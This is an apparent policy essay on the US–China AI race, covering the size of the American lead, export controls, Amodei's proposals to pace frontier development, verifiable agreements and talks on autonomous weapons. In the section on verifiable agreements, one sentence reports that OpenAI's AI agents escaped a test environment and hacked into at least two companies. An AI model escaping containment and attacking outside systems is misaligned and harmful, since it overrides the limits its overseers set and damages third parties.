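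Companies on both sides of the argument over chip controls have a financial interest in the outcome. Nvidia makes money from selling chips and opposes controls, while Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and wants stricter ones. At least one of them must be mistaken about which policy is better for the United States, but we can't tell which from their motives.

A statement is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's position. The commission supports export controls, so its statement that they helped to spur China's chip industry is useful. McFaul and Bresnick's acknowledgement that PLA tenders often require domestic technology is useful for the same reason.

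Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks that also funded CSET and RAND. The same foundation has therefore supported both critics of the race story and researchers whose work supports chip controls. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had already argued that China is not racing to AGI, co-wrote the paper behind the article, so the article's agreement with him is not independent confirmation.

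### Trump's condition on guardrails

In early November 2026, President Trump said of AI safety rules, "I don't mind guardrails," provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. This position is milder than opposing all regulation for fear of China. Under it, the case for any particular rule depends on how large the American lead is and how much the rule would reduce it.

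How much of its lead the United States would lose to a rule on AI companies depends on the kind of rule. If companies must test each model for a month before release but can work on the next one meanwhile, the country loses about a month of its lead, but only once. If a rule slows research itself by 10 per cent, the lead shrinks by a little over a month every year. A one-year lead would then last ten years if China kept its pace.

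China may not keep its pace, however. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the quality of a large model depends mainly on computing power, where America leads, and that new methods developed in one country soon spread to the other or get stolen. To the extent that Chinese companies improve by distilling and imitating American models, rules that slow the American models would also slow the Chinese ones. The essay argues that China is most likely to lead in applications, such as putting AI into factories. Safety tests for the largest models would do little to slow American companies in applications.

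## The evidence in arguments for restraint

People who want the United States to slow down also rely on claims about China, but the claims differ with the kind of restraint they propose. Unilateral restraint means slowing down without waiting for China. The United States would lose little by this if China isn't racing, or is so far behind that the United States would stay ahead anyway. Conditional restraint means slowing down only as much as the American lead allows, while protecting that lead. Its supporters need to know how big the lead is and whether export controls can preserve it. Mutual restraint means an agreement that limits both countries. China's intentions matter less here if each side can check what the other is doing.

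Most of this debate is about the largest general-purpose models, which private companies build. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate of how far apart the two armed forces are in their use of AI.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from this figure but suggests adding about two months, because Epoch dates models by their public release. American companies often keep their strongest models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

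The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates the gap from computing power instead. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how models have improved with computing power, that should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that Chinese companies make up half of that lead through distillation.

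| Estimate | Based on | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch | Public release dates | About 7 months |
| ChinaTalk | Epoch's figure plus unreleased models | About 9 months |
| IFP, with distillation | Computing power | About 6.5 months |
| IFP, without distillation | Computing power | About 13 months |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2025 | Computing power | 1 to 2 years |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | His own judgement | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

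Astral Codex Ten assumed a tenfold American advantage in computing power instead of a 16-fold one, but a longer lead, so it is uncertain how many months of lead a given computing advantage provides. IFP also had little evidence about distillation. Still, most of the estimates put the current gap at between six months and a year.

Single test results can suggest a much closer contest. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on a partisan website, reports that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. But a gap in points does not measure how many months one model is behind another, and one index covers only some of what a model can do.

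It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing or shrinking. In July 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese companies were rapidly closing it through distillation, as Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Anthropic was then asking for tighter export controls, so it had a reason to stress how fast Chinese companies were catching up. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a Hindustan Times column, says instead that the American lead was widening, and cites a Reuters report that tougher controls on chips and distillation were slowing Chinese progress within weeks. Epoch's figure is an average, so it can't settle a disagreement about a few recent months.

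### Would slowing down lose the lead?

If the United States is seven months ahead and stops for seven months, China will catch up in that time only if its companies can keep up their pace without new American models to learn from.

ChinaTalk describes Chinese AI companies as "drafting", like a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to save energy. They can do this by distilling American models, adopting methods that American companies have already proved, buying training data more cheaply a few months later, or stealing secrets. Suppose drafting gives them six months of progress. If American companies then tested each new model for an extra six months before releasing it, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap between them might hardly change.

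Limits on computing power might also reduce the American lead less than they seem to. IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months. That advantage is four doublings, so if IFP's estimate is right and every doubling is worth the same, American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose a little over three months. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that the United States could therefore regulate AI without an agreement with China.

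This argument is weaker if the United States also stops distillation, as most supporters of slowing down want. Anthropic says early evidence shows its new defences have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences last, Chinese companies will fall further behind, but their progress will also depend less on American releases. A later American slowdown would then slow them less, so the United States would use up its longer lead faster.

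Evidence that Beijing is not racing to build AGI gives only limited support to the case for unilateral restraint, because Chinese companies can be only seven months behind American ones even if their government is content to follow. The evidence does suggest that China would be slower to exploit an American pause, since moving ahead of the leader takes more computing power and original research than following. But Beijing could change its policy once it saw a chance to lead.

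Few military uses apart from cyber operations depend on the largest models, so a pause in developing those models would have little effect on either country's armed forces.

### What would a winner do next?

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks supporters of racing what would happen after the United States built AGI a year or two before China. In Gwern's scenario, the American programme itself starts the race. The United States displays its AGI, Xi Jinping realises how badly he has miscalculated, and China begins a crash programme, now knowing that AGI is possible and able to copy or steal much of the work.

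Gwern thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked the same question once they could see that Germany and Japan had no serious programme to build an atomic bomb. Their original reason for hurrying was gone, and success was bound to make the Soviet Union want a bomb too. Gwern also rejects the answer that AGI will produce a plan, arguing that greater intelligence doesn't help if the only workable plans are ones Americans would refuse to carry out, such as attacking China.

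Supporters of racing can reply that even a temporary advantage is worth having. If AI improves planning and supply for a year before China catches up, that advantage may deter a war in that year. This is a fair reply, but like the argument from gradual military gains, it doesn't justify taking large risks to reach AGI first.

If a year's lead in AGI would be of little use to the United States, it might also be of little use to China, and coming second would then be less dangerous than supporters of racing fear. Supporters of racing could answer that Beijing would be more willing to use its lead for coercion or sabotage. Spending records cannot support that claim, because it is about Chinese intentions.

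In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and supply also decide wars. He also asks how China would react if it saw the United States gaining an overwhelming lead.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down within a lead

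Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) is the best-known argument for conditional restraint. Its central condition, which Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, is that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian governments. If they slow down more, Amodei argues, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed five rules for American law:

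- Companies would assess the risks before they trained or used an advanced model internally, as well as before they released it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build its successors.
- The government could block the training or use of a model whose abilities had outrun its safeguards.

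Amodei calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

To protect the American lead in AI, the head of Anthropic wants the United States to block shipments of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, end Chinese access to data centres abroad and act against distillation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that stricter export controls would preserve the lead and so give companies room to be careful. He supports three export control bills, which lawmakers were trying to add to a defence bill that must pass before the end of the year, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

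#### What the proposal assumes about China

Amodei's estimate of the lead fits the others. His assumption that Chinese projects would not slow down has less support. Chinese regulators have held back products, including Baidu's chatbot in 2023, although their aim may have been censorship more than safety.

The lead is also short compared with the extra time he wants. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his hope, in the September essay, that slowing down would provide "even an extra year or two". If the United States is rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, his condition rules out a slowdown of that length unless the lead grows or China slows down too.

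The 60-to-90-day wait is more modest. If it stopped all of a company's research, it would use up 29 to 43 per cent of a seven-month lead. Researchers could keep working with older models, so the actual loss would be smaller, but it would recur with each new model the rule covered.

Amodei also does not say how large a lead would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington, "How far ahead is far ahead?", and nobody had a clear answer. Many wanted tighter controls first, so that the country would feel safe enough to slow down later. Qian thinks it may never feel that safe, because Americans look beyond China's models to its electricity, engineers and data, which do not make up for a shortage of advanced chips. They also mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. Commentators make the same mistake when they treat a guidance fund's target as money spent.

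Without a stated threshold for the lead, conditional restraint can turn into racing with a promise to stop later. A government that meant the promise could commit in advance, for example, to slowing down whenever an agreed measure showed a lead of more than nine months.

Slowing down is also in tension with holding China back. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, cites a model of a two-country race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one version, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to overtake it. The sprint ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. The column criticizes Amodei's September essay for having three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about AI accidents with Beijing.

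China's state-run Global Times called the September essay's proposal for restraint an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The chip controls that make slowing down feel safe in Washington may therefore make an agreement with Beijing harder to reach.

#### The "regulatory capture" objection

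David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, criticized Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, he argued that large companies can afford the fixed cost of tests and audits, while the many businesses that make small custom models cannot.

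The strength of this objection depends on which models the law would cover. Amodei's rules are for the most advanced models, so a firm that adapts a small model for its customers might never have to follow them. But Congress could set the threshold too low, and safety advocates want some rules for smaller models because users can download them and remove their safeguards.

Sacks had also objected in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead of everyone else that they could slow down without anyone's permission, as Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reports. Anthropic has since slowed down somewhat, waiting at least six more weeks before starting to train its next model. But Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful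 one, whereas a law would slow them all.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares some of Sacks's suspicion but not his dislike of regulation. He notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and he considers this a reason not to let the industry regulate itself.

Anthropic's motives for wanting the rules do not affect the evidence about China. Chinese models would still be about seven months behind even if Anthropic wanted the rules purely for profit.

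### Agreements that both sides can check

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace ...". Automated AI development means using AI to build better AI. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By early August, 1,324 people had signed the letter, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

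*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the letter's aim as building tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to SiliconANGLE, the signatories say such tools do not exist today.

The request for verification tools depends less on beliefs about China than the other arguments for restraint do. If China is racing, the United States needs a way to detect cheating before it can agree to limits, and if China isn't racing, it could use the same tools to prove that. Developing them also costs little compared with the harm from a mistaken slowdown or a mistaken race.

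Amodei's September essay describes four levels of agreement with China, according to The New Indian Express. The lowest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and the highest is a full pause. One level in between is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles.

Satellites could count missile launchers, but they can't measure how fast AI is improving itself. According to the column, a better example is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance.

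#### What inspectors could and could not check

Advanced chips and large training runs are the easiest things to limit, and much easier than software, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.

| Possible limit | How the other side could check | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Number of advanced chips | Factory and sales records, inspections | Smuggle chips or make them secretly |
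| Very large training runs | Satellite images and power use to find data centres, then inspections and computer logs | Split the work between sites, or disguise it as ordinary use |
| AI that helps build better AI | Evaluators inside the companies | Move the work to a hidden team |
| Autonomy in weapons | Demonstrations and tests | Change the software afterwards |
| Small military AI projects | Published tenders, spying | Keep the contract secret |

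After finding a data centre, inspectors would also need to see records of what its chips had been used for, and both governments would worry about exposing commercial and military secrets. American companies have begun to let in outside evaluators, but Chinese companies would have to accept similar scrutiny, as would any military laboratory able to train a large model.

A limit on training would also weaken with time. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling to about a quarter of its previous level each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $160 million today would cost $10 million in two years. A fixed limit on the size of training runs would allow increasingly capable models, so the two countries would have to keep lowering it.

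An agreement monitored through data centres' power use would miss military projects as small as those in most PLA tenders, because they wouldn't show up in it. A drone that waits for an operator's approval before firing can look identical to one that doesn't, and an army could convert one into the other with a software update.

Imperfect verification can be enough if the United States has a large enough lead. Suppose China secretly broke a limit and the United States took three months to notice. If the United States had been seven months ahead, it would probably still be ahead and could resume its own work. If the two countries had been level, the delay might put China ahead. A lead therefore makes an agreement safer for the United States, but it might also make China refuse an agreement that kept it behind.

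Both governments would also have to want an agreement. In September Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global slowdown. In November Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a proposal from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, but neither Washington nor Beijing has signed one.

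### Military AI diplomacy

Governments have negotiated about military AI separately, with modest results. The most important statement by the United States and China came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru. According to the White House, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The statement is short and not binding, and neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command system. It is also weak evidence of restraint, since leaders have their own strong reasons not to let software start a nuclear war. But it shows that the two governments can agree that one military use of AI is too dangerous, even while they compete in others.

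US and Chinese support for the documents produced at international summits on responsible military AI has declined. Both countries endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. Neither endorsed the declaration at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

None of these texts is binding, so a signature shows less about a country's plans than a verified limit would. A refusal to sign is also hard to interpret, because a government may object to the wording or the hosts rather than the principle.

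#### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. For more than a decade, governments have discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that the convention's 2021 review conference sent the question back to a group of experts after Russia, the United States and others resisted a binding agreement. The next review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, made only a little more progress. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a treaty, and about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly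 soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents.

The conference instead gave the experts two years to draft an international instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate says "develop" because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate one. It pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding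 treaty* (2026).

The American position has hardened. In December 2023 the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons, while China abstained and Russia voted against it. In 2025 the United States voted against another resolution on the subject.

China's position is easy to misread, because it supports banning some autonomous weapons but defines them very narrowly. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it listed five basic characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

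- They carry enough explosive or other means to kill.
- They work without any human intervention or control from start to finish.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- They can learn from their surroundings and develop abilities beyond what humans expect.

Few armies would want a weapon with all five of China's characteristics. Suppose an operator sends a drone to search an area, where it picks out a tank and attacks without the operator's approval. The drone is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, which News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. But if the operator can call it back, it lacks at least one of the five characteristics, so a ban on weapons with all five would not cover it.

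China could therefore sign such a ban and still build most of the autonomous weapons that PLA writers describe, so its support for a ban is poor evidence that it intends to hold back. In 2021 the US delegation said it preferred a non-binding text that clarified existing law, so American opposition to a treaty does not prove a plan to build uncontrollable weapons either.

#### Talks about decision support

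American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in July 2026, according to Reuters. CSET has suggested decision-support systems as another subject for discussion. A commander who relied too heavily on these systems could misread a crisis.

Talks on this subject would not require either country to give up a weapon or admit inspectors. Officials could discuss which decisions they leave to people, how they test the software, and how to contact each other when a system reports an attack that may not be real. Neither side could verify the answers, and each would have a reason to exaggerate how careful it was. But a country that adopted better tests after such talks would benefit even if the other had lied, because its own commanders would make fewer mistakes.

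It is uncertain how interested the PLA would be in discussing escalation. Wang and colleagues found that its recent journals pay little attention to the subject, so the Americans might have to persuade the PLA that escalation is a serious problem before the two sides could discuss how to deal with it.
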